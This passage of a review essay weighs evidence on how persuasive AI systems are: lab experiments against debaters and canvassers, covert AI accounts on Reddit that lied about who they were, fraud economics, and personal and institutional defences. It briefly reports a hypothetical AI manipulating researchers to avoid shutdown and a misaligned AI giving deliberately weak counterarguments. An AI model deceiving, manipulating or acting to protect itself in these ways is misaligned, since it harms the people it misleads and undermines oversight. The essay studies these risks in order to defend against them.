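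Experiments on actual conversations are evidence against this view. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's view, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought its position was fixed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion. They saw little point in arguing with it, so they defended their own view less.

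This is the best evidence against the idea that people will discount bots, but the participants had agreed to have the conversation, and its topic, when to go jogging, wasn't tied to their identity. Outside a study, someone who thinks it pointless to argue with a bot may stop reading. Openly using AI might therefore lose an operator many conversations while making the remaining ones more effective.

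Hiding the agent brings other difficulties. A fake friend needs months to earn trust, and a website can charge for each account, which is affordable for one person but not for a propagandist with thousands of bots. Discovery can also backfire. Alexander writes that he would never buy another Pepsi if a friend he had talked to every day for a year turned out to be a Pepsi bot. He gives a 95% chance that in 2030 fewer than a tenth of his readers will report that they had a good friend for more than a month who proved to be a chatbot or whom they strongly suspected of being one. An agent can instead slip its message into ordinary conversations, but it then has to wait for the subject to come up. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of this moved opinion by only about 1 point.

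A hidden agent can persuade people more easily where they ask for arguments. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts changed minds at a rate around the 98th percentile of users. They also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The researchers dropped the study after a backlash, which somewhat supports Alexander's point about discovery, but a scammer who plans to disappear after being paid has no reputation to lose.

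### Rival persuaders

If one party uses a persuasive agent, its opponent will probably get one too, and the two may cancel out. If each agent talks to 10,000 undecided voters and wins over 5% of them, both parties gain 500 votes and the margin stays the same. If one side manages only 6,000 conversations, it gains 300 votes, which leaves its opponent with a net gain of 200. Competition then removes most of the stronger side's advantage, but not all of it. The net gain also grows as the agents become more persuasive. If both won over 10% of voters instead of 5%, the stronger side's net gain would be 400 votes.

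Persuaders also compete with each other for attention. Alexander imagines someone with room for five bot friends and twenty bot influencers, and expects most of those bots to promote something other than politics. Simon and Altay cite research finding that as people see more advertisements, they become more sceptical and remember less. Repeated contact may therefore work for the first operator to try it but stop working once everyone does it.

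The two sides' bots can cancel each other out only if both sides have roughly equal access to them, and Alexander doubts they will. He expects the side with more supporters and friendlier technology companies to get better bots sooner. So he worries more about bots that drown out dissent than about fringe falsehoods, especially in China, where the government already pays people to post propaganda. An authoritarian government can also ban its opponents' bots.

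The facts could also give one side an advantage. Simon and Altay cite an experiment in which a model greatly reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones, such as the CIA's secret MK-Ultra programme. If this holds generally, an agent with the evidence on its side should beat an equally skilled rival, which would be welcome. They admit, however, that a model can select facts to support a dubious position. And in much of commerce, nobody argues the other side. For example, nobody pays for an agent to talk a pensioner out of buying a timeshare when the company's agent calls her.

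### Deals that benefit both sides

Most of these obstacles depend on the operator wanting something the other person has no reason to give. But Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to show them that it is in their interest, which is easiest when it's true. An AI might be far better than any human at finding actions that benefit both the person and its operator. Binder treats this as a lower bound on how persuasive AI could become, since deception could only add to it.

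He draws a comparison with a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell shares and keeps the difference between the two prices. The market maker produces nothing tangible, but lets buyers and sellers trade when they want to. Lyndon Johnson did something similar as Democratic leader in the US Senate. He treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades and persuaded senators to swap, so that they got seats they valued more and he gained influence over them, though many disliked and distrusted him. An AI could look for such trades among millions of people, and each person it helped would have a reason to tell it more next time.

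Much of the sceptics' case doesn't apply to persuasion that works by solving people's problems. People make time for that kind of help and can accept it without giving up a loyalty, and the persuader can be open about what it gains. Competing persuaders don't cancel each other out either, because competition pushes them to offer better terms.

Offering deals is less useful to a political campaign. One vote rarely changes anything for the person who casts it, and the law forbids paying for it, so a campaign has few deals to offer an ordinary voter. Johnson's colleagues also had to deal with him. A stranger's excellent offer looks much like a scam until the stranger has a reputation, so any new operator still faces the problem of scarce attention.

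Binder's argument weakens the fear that AI will trick people, but it leaves the worry that AI will steer them towards options that benefit its operator. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who argues that the success of fact-based persuasion is good news about how reasonable people are. Accepting a good deal is reasonable too, but a better one may be available. Suppose an assistant truthfully tells a woman that a new insurance policy would save her £80 a year, and the assistant's operator earns a commission if she buys it. Another policy would save her £120 but pays no commission. If she switches to the first policy, she is better off than before and every claim she heard was true, but the assistant has steered her away from a policy that would save her another £40 a year.

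Binder raises the possibility of a second AI that works only for the person receiving the offers and compares them. But his main concern is power. Each person may gain from their own deal but still prefer that the AI not become so powerful. Someone who refuses loses the whole benefit and does almost nothing to stop others from accepting. Competing AIs might keep each other's gains small, or the one with a slight lead might find better trades and pull further ahead. His argument therefore gives reason to worry about who ends up with influence, even if nobody is deceived.

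### Where the two views disagree about the facts

Linch rates the real-world persuasiveness of present systems as low, based more on the lack of visible effects than on experiments, which mostly test a single text conversation. Linch points out that the canvassers in the fundraising experiment were seeking only fractions of a pound. But Linch's definition of persuasion includes the skills of capturing attention and building relationships. Under that definition, scarce attention is partly a problem that a better system could learn to solve, much as a campaign can test opening lines. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI fully automates AI research, but still ranks it among the most important capabilities to worry about.

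Evidence on the following questions would help to decide between the two views.

| Question | If AI can learn to move people | If attention and loyalty are the limits |
|---|---|---|
| With a willing audience, does AI persuade better than skilled people? | Yes, by a growing margin | Perhaps, but willing audiences are rare |
| Does knowing the person make an argument much stronger? | Yes, and more data helps further | Only slightly, beyond a few basic traits |
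| Do new opinions last and lead to votes, purchases or gifts? | Often enough to repay the operator | Most fade or never lead to action |
| How many people answer an agent they didn't ask for, and keep talking? | More, as operators test their approaches | Few, and fewer as messages multiply |
| Do people discount what they know an AI wrote? | No, they argue back less | Yes, or they stop reading |
| Can an assistant or companion change its user's settled views over months? | Yes, if it keeps the user's trust | Hardly more than a spouse can |
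| Do rival agents cancel out? | Not where one side has better access | Mostly, in contested elections |

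## The view that individuals must defend themselves, and the view that institutions must

Most AI persuasion may stay weak because people have limited attention, but they will still listen to some agents. People disagree about who should protect these listeners. One view relies mainly on people's own habits, such as whom they talk to, for how long, and when they make decisions. The other relies on developers, platforms and governments, which can change the agents or the rules for using them.

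### The argument by elimination

The argument for individual defence is that people must protect themselves because no other defence is fully reliable. Burtell and Woodside (2023) make most of this argument in *Artificial Influence*. They examine four possible defences and conclude that none is airtight.

A ban on persuasive AI would have to define persuasion, and almost anything can persuade. Burtell and Woodside cite Thailand's government, which supports Thai restaurants abroad to improve people's opinion of the country. A ban covering every such method would outlaw much of AI, and a narrower one would leave loopholes. Governments could instead restrict the most persuasive systems to trusted organisations, but the internet crosses borders, and few countries would trust each other with such systems.

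Laws could require AI agents to identify themselves, and developers could hide a signature in the text their models write, but AI can still persuade people when they know it is AI.

Developers could also try to make models truthful. A narrowly truthful model avoids stating anything it could have recognised as probably false. A broadly truthful one also avoids misleading people with true statements. Burtell and Woodside consider broad truthfulness more desirable but narrow truthfulness more achievable. The campaign agent that described only the judge's four rulings for burglary defendants would be narrowly but not broadly truthful. Training a model to be honest, meaning to say what it believes, might also backfire by rewarding it for believing convenient falsehoods.

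Courts could make operators pay for the harm they cause, but in 2023 Burtell and Woodside knew of no major liability case that had succeeded. American regulators also don't assess vague boasts such as "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers discount them. Customers may take the same boast more seriously from an assistant they trust.

Rules also do little against operators who ignore them. In 2023, renting enough computing power to run an open model the size of GPT-3 already cost less than $20 an hour. A stolen model, unlike a stolen centrifuge, can also be copied endlessly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about hackers, who can run open models offline, where nobody can monitor them. Banning only commercial persuasion could shift power towards criminals and governments.

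McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, quotes a Stanford team who wrote that success in persuasion is "ultimately in the hands of the person receiving the persuasive appeal", and adds that people are naturally wary of speakers who seem untrustworthy. If nobody else can stop every agent, but a person can always stop listening or refuse to act, the person's own caution looks like the main defence.

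Burtell and Woodside don't go that far. They call on both individuals and governments to act, and expect liability and advertising law to help but not to be enough. Their position seems right, since the elimination argument depends on rejecting each institutional measure for being imperfect, and individual caution is imperfect too.

Imperfect measures can still help a lot. Suppose that of every 1,000 calls from AI sales agents, 900 come from registered companies and 100 from criminals abroad. If regulation stops 80% of the companies' calls and none of the criminals', 280 calls remain, over a third of them from criminals. The elimination argument is therefore much stronger for criminals than for companies with offices and bank accounts that a regulator can reach.

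### A pledge that failed, and the recommended habits

In 2025, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, urged readers to minimise their direct use of chatbots. The writer feared that chatbots could drive users into psychosis, and that a hostile AI might do this deliberately to researchers who could shut it down. The advice rests on a rule of thumb that the longer you argue with someone, the more likely you are to influence what they do.

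The writer's example is a timeshare company that offered the writer's grandparents a free holiday worth thousands of dollars if they spent a few hours alone in a room with a salesman. The writer describes them as very bright, and they had publicly pledged not to buy, but they bought anyway.

This is one family's story, and couples who took the holiday and kept their money have less reason to tell theirs. It also doesn't show whether the length of the meeting mattered more than the salesman's skill. But if the story is a reason to limit time with a persuader, it is an equally good reason not to rely on pledges, because the grandparents made one and it failed.

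Several commenters were unconvinced by the post. One found the case reasonable but could hardly imagine giving up such useful tools. Others thought the threat implausible, because driving customers mad is bad for business and the known cases could be accidents in which a model played along with the user. Another doubted that a model with no memory of earlier chats could influence someone over time, though an operator can get round this by storing records. These objections are stronger against a scheming chatbot than against a sales agent, whose operator has an obvious reason to keep people talking. The writer concedes that personal precautions would be practically useless against a fully superintelligent AI.

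The habits that this view recommends are mostly familiar advice about salesmen and fraudsters:

- Don't reply to an agent you didn't contact.
- End the call when the agent starts to press you, and don't explain why, because the agent can answer any reason you give.
- Set a time limit before you start.
- Never buy, donate, sign or promise anything during the conversation.
- Check claims through a separate channel. If a caller claims to be from your bank, hang up and ring the number on your card.
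- Ask a second assistant for the opposing case.

The timeshare story suggests that some of these habits are more reliable than others. A rule against deciding during the conversation is a pledge that people have to keep when the pressure is greatest. Not replying avoids the pressure. Requiring someone else's agreement also helps, as with a joint account that needs two signatures for large payments.

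*Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, a literature survey, recommends involving several people in high-stakes decisions, since an agent is less likely to manipulate all of them. It also cites Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which participants went along with a group's unanimous wrong answer about a third of the time, but only 5% to 10% of the time when there was a single dissenter. The survey suggests that another language model could play the dissenter, although Asch's dissenters were people.

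The second assistant needs to be independent of the first. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI is discrediting a longtime adviser. When the politician asks the AI for evidence against its claims, it offers the weakest counterarguments available.

### The cost of vigilance

People who want institutions to take responsibility can accept all of these habits as good advice and still object to relying on them, partly because they take time. Five minutes a day spent checking what agents have said adds up to about 30 hours a year. For 50 million adults, that is 1.5 billion hours a year, often spent checking the same products that one inspector could have checked for everybody.

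Avoiding AI altogether can also be harmful. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) warns that people who refuse systems that would help them choose better may become ineffective, especially if their competitors use such systems. It also warns that people who let automated systems frame too many of their choices may end up with a kind of "autocomplete for life".

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophy paper, argues that if highly persuasive AI is common but not reliably truthful, people have less justification for beliefs they form through argument. Suppose half the claims a voter hears are true, and she hears convincing arguments for 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. A claim with a convincing argument is then 80% likely to be true. If AI raises the share of false claims with convincing arguments to 70%, that likelihood falls to 53%. She reasons as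 well as before, but hearing a convincing argument for a claim now raises the likelihood that it is true only from 50% to 53%. She can check the sources, but this takes more time.

Vigilance is also harder for some people than others. In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (2026), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt writes that many of the harms so far have affected children, the elderly and people with existing mental health problems. He expects more people to become vulnerable as AI improves, and in the worst case everyone.

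*Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* describes research in which older Americans became more vulnerable to financial exploitation about two weeks after they became lonelier. One likely reason is that isolated people have nobody to ask about an offer, so they can't easily use habits that involve a second person. A carer may then have to protect them. AARP, an American organisation for older people, advises that people caring for a relative with cognitive decline may need to review the relative's chatbot history every week.

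Age alone may be a poor guide to who is at risk. *When AI Persuades* (2026) tested whether people trusted an AI less when it gave misleading explanations. Older participants reduced their trust more than the youngest did, while participants with less formal education reduced theirs relatively little. The case for special protection seems stronger for lonely people than for old people in general.

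Relying on individual caution also makes it easier to blame the victims of fraud. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people and institutions often hesitate to report AI-driven fraud because they are embarrassed or fear further harm. Their silence makes it harder to warn other potential targets.

### Why a whole society can't be immune

Mark Esposito, Josh Entsminger and Terence Tse, writing in Diplomatic Courier in 2024, argue that no society can inoculate itself against persuasive AI, because it would have to make every person immune. That standard is too high, because fraud stops being profitable well before everyone can resist it. Cautious people therefore give careless ones some protection.

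But AI makes fraud profitable even against much more cautious people. Suppose each successful fraud brings in £200. If human callers cost £2 a call, the fraud makes money only when more than one call in 100 succeeds. If an AI agent costs 10p a call, it makes money when more than one in 2,000 succeeds. People would have to become 20 times harder to fool to make up for the cheaper calls. Public education could still prevent many frauds, but by itself it probably couldn't make fraud unprofitable.

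### What one person can't see

Some manipulation is visible only to someone who can compare many conversations. In *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, Lachman (2026) imagines a nurse who has told her employer's AI platform about her poor sleep, her burnout and her money worries after a divorce. The hospital is short of staff and offers shifts at a reduced rate, and she asks the chatbot whether to take them. If it says yes, that might be good advice, but to check for manipulation she would need to know what it told the other nurses and whether it pushed harder on those in debt. Lachman notes that watchdogs and the press can't check this for her because the conversations are private.

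Influence on social media can be just as hard to recognise. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, describe accounts linked to an operation in China that used AI to write polarising posts for both sides of the political spectrum. Someone who saw only one side's posts could easily have taken them for the work of ordinary partisans.

Individual caution also can't correct an imbalance of power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the possibility that the companies supplying persuasive AI will gain power even if every campaign has equal access to it. McKenna worries most that a few powerful actors will dominate what he calls the "marketplace of arguments". A voter who carefully weighs every argument she hears may still never hear the ones those actors chose not to spread. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes a danger to humanity's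 collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, which no individual can protect alone.

Supporters of institutional action have proposed several remedies. Steinhardt wants independent evaluations, clearer liability for harm, and disclosure of what companies reward their models for in training. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) suggests separating product recommendations from commercial goals, after finding that transparency did little to weaken persuasion. Ginis and Klein, in an opinion piece for the Belgian newspaper De Standaard, call for a coalition to protect people's thinking, like the one that now protects software from AI-driven threats.

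These remedies have weaknesses too. Steinhardt's list of those with a motive to exploit people includes governments that want to control their citizens and developers that want more engagement. An auditor looking for manipulation may have to read private conversations. A commenter on Steinhardt's post warned that a good simulation of how AI affects people would help others learn to manipulate them. One reply was that a company with many users can already experiment on them, so simulations mainly help outside evaluators.

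Some institutional measures also depend on individuals to act. A cooling-off period, which lets buyers cancel a purchase, would have helped the grandparents only if they had used it. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* cites research in which only about 1% of customers cancelled after receiving written notice.

### What each side must show

The individual view is right only if people, including those who are lonely or ill, can keep these habits under pressure. The habits must also stop harmful persuasion without making people ignore good advice. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a 15-minute exercise reduced AI persuasion, though it may also weaken persuasion that helps people. The view also requires most of the harm to come from agents that people can recognise and avoid.

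The institutional view is right only if rules reach the operators that do most of the harm. The rules must also reduce total harm, which they won't do if lawful operators withdraw and criminals take their place. And institutions must be able to inspect AI agents without abusing that access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds mixed evidence for every proposed way of limiting manipulation, so supporters of this view still have much to prove.

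Whether individuals or institutions should lead the defense depends largely on who does the harm. People will have to rely heavily on their own habits if it is mostly fraudsters abroad. If it is mostly companies whose assistants people consult every day, few users will check every answer, and regulators are better placed to act.

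## Whether AI changes minds better than people do, and why

When people agree to a typed conversation about politics, AI models from 2025 and 2026 change their minds more than skilled, well-paid human persuaders do. This lead is fairly new and depends heavily on how much a model can write in a few minutes. Most of the persuasive effect fades within months.

### From parity to a lead

Early language models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies in which 17,422 participants received arguments from either a model or a human. The models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. In the earlier example of a charge for driving into the city centre, that difference would be about half a point out of 100.

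Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation between the results behind this average came from real differences between the studies, not from chance. Their search ended in May 2025, and nine of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-4 models. Seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. When the researchers analyzed which study features affected the results, AI did much better in conversations than in single messages. But GPT-3 also did better than GPT-4 in the same analysis, which suggests that 12 results were too few to separate the causes.

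Even single messages from AI could sometimes persuade people more than messages from professionals. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) showed 4,955 Americans messages written by GPT-4 or by political consultants. GPT-4's ordinary messages moved opinion 2 to 3 points further on average. This advantage came from positions associated with the American right, such as the claim that US elections are rigged. GPT-4 and the consultants were about equally persuasive on left-leaning positions, so the consultants may have been worse at writing for the right.

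In many of the early studies, the human persuaders had little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered theirs money in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In the study, 888 quiz takers each answered ten questions that had two possible answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing.

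Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (46% against 35%) than for right ones (89% against 85%), where there was less room to improve. Quiz takers got 70% of the questions right when they worked alone, 62% when a human was misleading them and 55% when Claude was.

In a second experiment, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 showed no clear overall lead over humans, although it misled people more often. This comparison is weaker because the researchers reused the human results from the first experiment.

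Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about a point with each question, mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, they followed it 60% of the time, down from 73%. Rejecting a human's wrong answer made almost no difference to how often they followed that human later.

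### Against champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) is the toughest test so far. Three of its four experiments measured attitudes, and the fourth was a fundraising contest. In the attitude experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. They then talked with a randomly assigned human or AI persuader, without being told which it was. They rated the policy again after the conversation, which typically lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes.

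The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Each was told to use facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the earlier British experiments.

The researchers made an unusual effort to find good human opponents. Before the main experiments, they held a three-week tournament for 1,154 people on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. After four elimination rounds, they invited the best 87 back. For comparison, they also recruited 132 Prolific users who had not been selected for skill. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the policies, voting for those they expected to argue most persuasively. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

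In each of the three skilled groups, the top four persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for every conversation, about £8 on average, based on how well they did compared with the AI.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
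| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 paid hours of research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 1 week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Skill matters, since the debaters moved people almost twice as far as the random laypeople did. But AI's lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' 3.6-point lead over the laypeople. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, perhaps because their experience was in raising money in person rather than arguing about pensions in writing.

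An average could hide a few people who were better than AI, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The best individual moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, 4.0 less than the AI did. These estimates are rough because each debater had only about 20 conversations, and the method pulls extreme scores towards the average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were higher than AI's by a margin that would usually be considered statistically significant. If everyone had been exactly as good as AI, chance would have produced about 16 such estimates.

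AI led on all ten policies, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed and somewhat larger among those who knew little about the subject. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on which group the human came from. In two of the experiments, slightly more people dropped out when they had a human partner, but AI stayed ahead even when the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about the missing answers.

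### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Forty-three of the debaters returned for a second contest. They first spent eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions and see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

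After the coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have made no difference to it. AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger. The coaching lasted only eight hours, but the debaters were experienced and had a cash incentive to learn from the tool.

The researchers then made the AI's replies about as short and slow as the debaters'. In the first experiment, the AI's replies had averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Over a whole conversation, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words and a coached debater wrote roughly 300. After the change, the AI wrote about 51 words at a time and waited about 92 seconds before each reply.

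With its length and speed limited, the AI tied the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The full-speed AI beat the slowed version by 4.2 points. People were randomly assigned to the two versions, so the limit on length and speed must have caused that difference. The number of exchanges can't explain it, since it was about the same for both versions.

Even when slowed, the AI matched champion debaters who had prepared for weeks, so it would presumably have beaten the random laypeople comfortably. An operator could run thousands of such conversations at once and has no reason to slow the AI down.

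The experiment may exaggerate AI's lead because it restricted how human persuaders could write. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep people from submitting AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A volunteer who texts voters for a real campaign can paste in prepared answers, which would deliver more information per minute but might fit the conversation less well.

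### Whether facts explain the lead

The researchers' preferred explanation is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The full-speed AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 conditions, each a group of human persuaders or a type of AI in one of the experiments, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

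The participants' ratings fit this explanation. People who talked to the slowed AI rated its arguments about 12 points weaker than people who talked to the full-speed version did, and said they had learned about 12 points less. They rated how well it understood them only 7 points lower, and it seemed more human to them.

This doesn't prove that the claims persuaded people. No experiment randomly varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. The slowed AI also gave fewer examples, answered fewer objections and made people wait. Across the 13 conditions, almost anything that increases with the amount of text would have correlated closely with persuasion.

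The number of claims alone also doesn't easily explain the debaters' results. A rise of 54%, or about 1.6 claims, implies that they went from roughly 3 claims per conversation to 4.6. The slowed AI made about 12 and persuaded people no better. The full-speed AI made about three times as many claims as the slowed AI and gained 4.2 points, so if only the number of claims mattered, the slowed AI should have beaten the debaters by several points. Perhaps the debaters chose better facts, or made up for having fewer in some other way.

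*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) provides further evidence against the theory. It reports two experiments with 19,145 people on two American policies: a $15 minimum wage and cheaper state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Some models received a plain instruction to persuade, and others received the British experiments' instruction to use facts and evidence. In the second experiment, the models argued against whatever view the participant held. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took its side.

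| Model in the second experiment | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

The instruction to use facts gave no overall advantage and nearly halved GPT-5's effect. The researchers also had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasive strategies. Heavier use of sources and numbers was almost unrelated to how far people moved. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person sign a petition, had the strongest relationship.

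These ratings have their own weakness, because the models chose their strategies during the conversation. A model is more likely to ask someone to sign a petition if they are already starting to agree, and to argue if they resist. So the calls to action may have resulted from successful persuasion rather than caused it. The drop in GPT-5's effect is harder to dismiss, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. It shows that telling a model to use evidence doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

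AI may be more persuasive partly because it sounds more confident. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. Claude also used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". In a statistical model, this wording accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's nearly 8-point advantage. The amount of text explained no clear share when the model included both factors. But DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude and was less persuasive, so certainty can't be the whole explanation.

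A better test would fix the length and timing of each reply and vary only the number of claims, for example by comparing 300-word replies that contain two facts with 300-word replies that contain eight. The result would matter for defence, because correcting false claims should weaken an agent's influence if particular facts persuade people, but may help very little if the number of claims is what impresses them.

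### Which models persuade best

Claude was the most persuasive model in both American experiments when the two instructions were combined, and Grok was generally the least. The first experiment, in August 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. The second, in November, used the models in the table. On the minimum wage, where the estimates were most precise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led Grok 4 by 6 points, which is unlikely to be chance, and GPT-5 by about 2 points, which could easily be chance.

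The models' ranking also depends on the instruction they are given. GPT-5 with the plain instruction did as well as Claude with the instruction to use facts. An operator can test several instructions and keep the best, so a comparison that uses the same instruction for every model may underestimate how persuasive some of them can be.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models with real campaign advertising. On tuition for immigrants, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 points, and the AI conversations raised it by 20.3. A fault left the planned minimum-wage video blank, so the researchers used a result from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants. They estimated that the advertisement would have raised support by about 6 points, compared with 13.6 for the AI conversations. But people spent longer with the AI than with the video, so these comparisons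 don't show that AI is more persuasive than a human would be in the same time.

Newer releases have replaced all seven models in these experiments, as well as the models that faced the debaters and canvassers. Linch complains that academic studies lag well behind the systems people use. The newer models may be more persuasive, but not necessarily, because a company can change how a model argues or make it refuse to campaign, and an older version may respond better to a particular instruction. The two American experiments can't show how much newer models improved, because the second targeted only people who disagreed and the first did not.

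### What remains after five to ten months

In September 2026, the British researchers asked their participants about the same policies again. A median of ten months had passed since the debater experiments and five months since the canvasser experiment. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers hadn't planned this survey when they registered the experiments, and the people who replied may have differed from those who didn't.

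A single conversation therefore has little influence on a decision made long afterward. If a campaign held one with each voter in January, little of the effect would remain by November, whereas the same conversation in the last week before the election could still have most of its effect. The fading hardly matters for a purchase or a signature that happens immediately.

The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. About 15% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. In the earlier British experiments, about 40% remained after one month, and if it had kept shrinking at that rate, only about 1% would have been left after five months. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and policies, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts.

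Repeated conversations could in principle sustain the effect. Suppose each monthly conversation moved someone by 12.9 points and 40% of the accumulated change survived until the next one. The person's opinion would eventually be about 9 points above its starting level just before each conversation and about 22 points above it just after. This estimate is optimistic for the operator because it assumes that every conversation has the same effect. Later conversations would probably add less, because the agent would run out of new arguments and the most persuadable people would already have moved.

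Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect, but nobody has yet tested an agent that argues openly about the same policy every month. Claude's shrinking lead in the quiz suggests that people may grow harder to persuade, particularly after they catch the agent pushing something false. If repetition works, it will favour operators whose agents people already talk to every week over a campaign that has to persuade people to start each conversation.

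### Strangers, typing and telephones

AI's lead comes from studies in which paid volunteers had agreed to hold the conversations. The studies compare how well AI and people argue once someone is listening, but they don't measure how many people would listen in the first place. Linch calls the result robust but the set-up contrived, which seems fair.

The human persuaders in these experiments were strangers to their listeners. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cautions that AI may not have the same advantage over people whom the listener already knows and trusts. A debating champion has 14 minutes to earn the confidence that a voter's sister, doctor or union representative may have had for years. A campaign that recruits supporters to talk with their own friends therefore uses existing trust, which the human persuaders in these experiments did not have.

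Ethical limits may also make AI look less persuasive in experiments than it could be when used dishonestly. Linch cites two tests of GPT-4o's arguments in the style of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Contractors paid by OpenAI rated the arguments at around the 78th percentile of human arguments. In the covert Zurich experiment, the AI accounts also lied about who they were, and they reached about the 98th percentile. The tests measured different things, so the lies may not explain the gap, but a scammer would be free to tell similar lies.

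Speech could reduce AI's advantage. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people commonly speak at around 150, so a human persuader could say much more by telephone than in text. An AI agent would need about two minutes to read out a 294-word reply, and most people would interrupt long before the end. If much of AI's lead in text comes from how fast it supplies information, a good human caller might match it. But an AI caller would still know more facts than most people and could make thousands of calls at once, so an operator might prefer it even if it were no more persuasive.

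## Whether knowing the person makes a message more persuasive

Most experiments find that giving an AI information about a person makes its arguments only slightly more persuasive to them, though campaigns and companies can buy a great deal of such information. The largest experiment found an average gain of less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

If tailoring a message to the person makes it much more persuasive, whoever holds personal data has an advantage, and privacy law becomes an important defence. But if one strong message works on nearly everyone, a campaign with no data can persuade almost as well as a company with a file on every voter, and hiding personal details gives people little protection.

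### Four kinds of personal information

Personalisation means adapting a message to what the operator knows about the person. Political personalisation aimed at individuals or very small groups is often called microtargeting. The table shows how an agent might use four kinds of information to argue for a charge on cars entering a city centre.

| Kind | Data the agent needs | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
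| Demographic facts | Age, gender, job or party, from a form, a voter list or a data broker | Tell a pensioner that buses will run on time |
| Personality | A questionnaire, or a guess from social media posts | Stress safer streets to someone who worries a lot |
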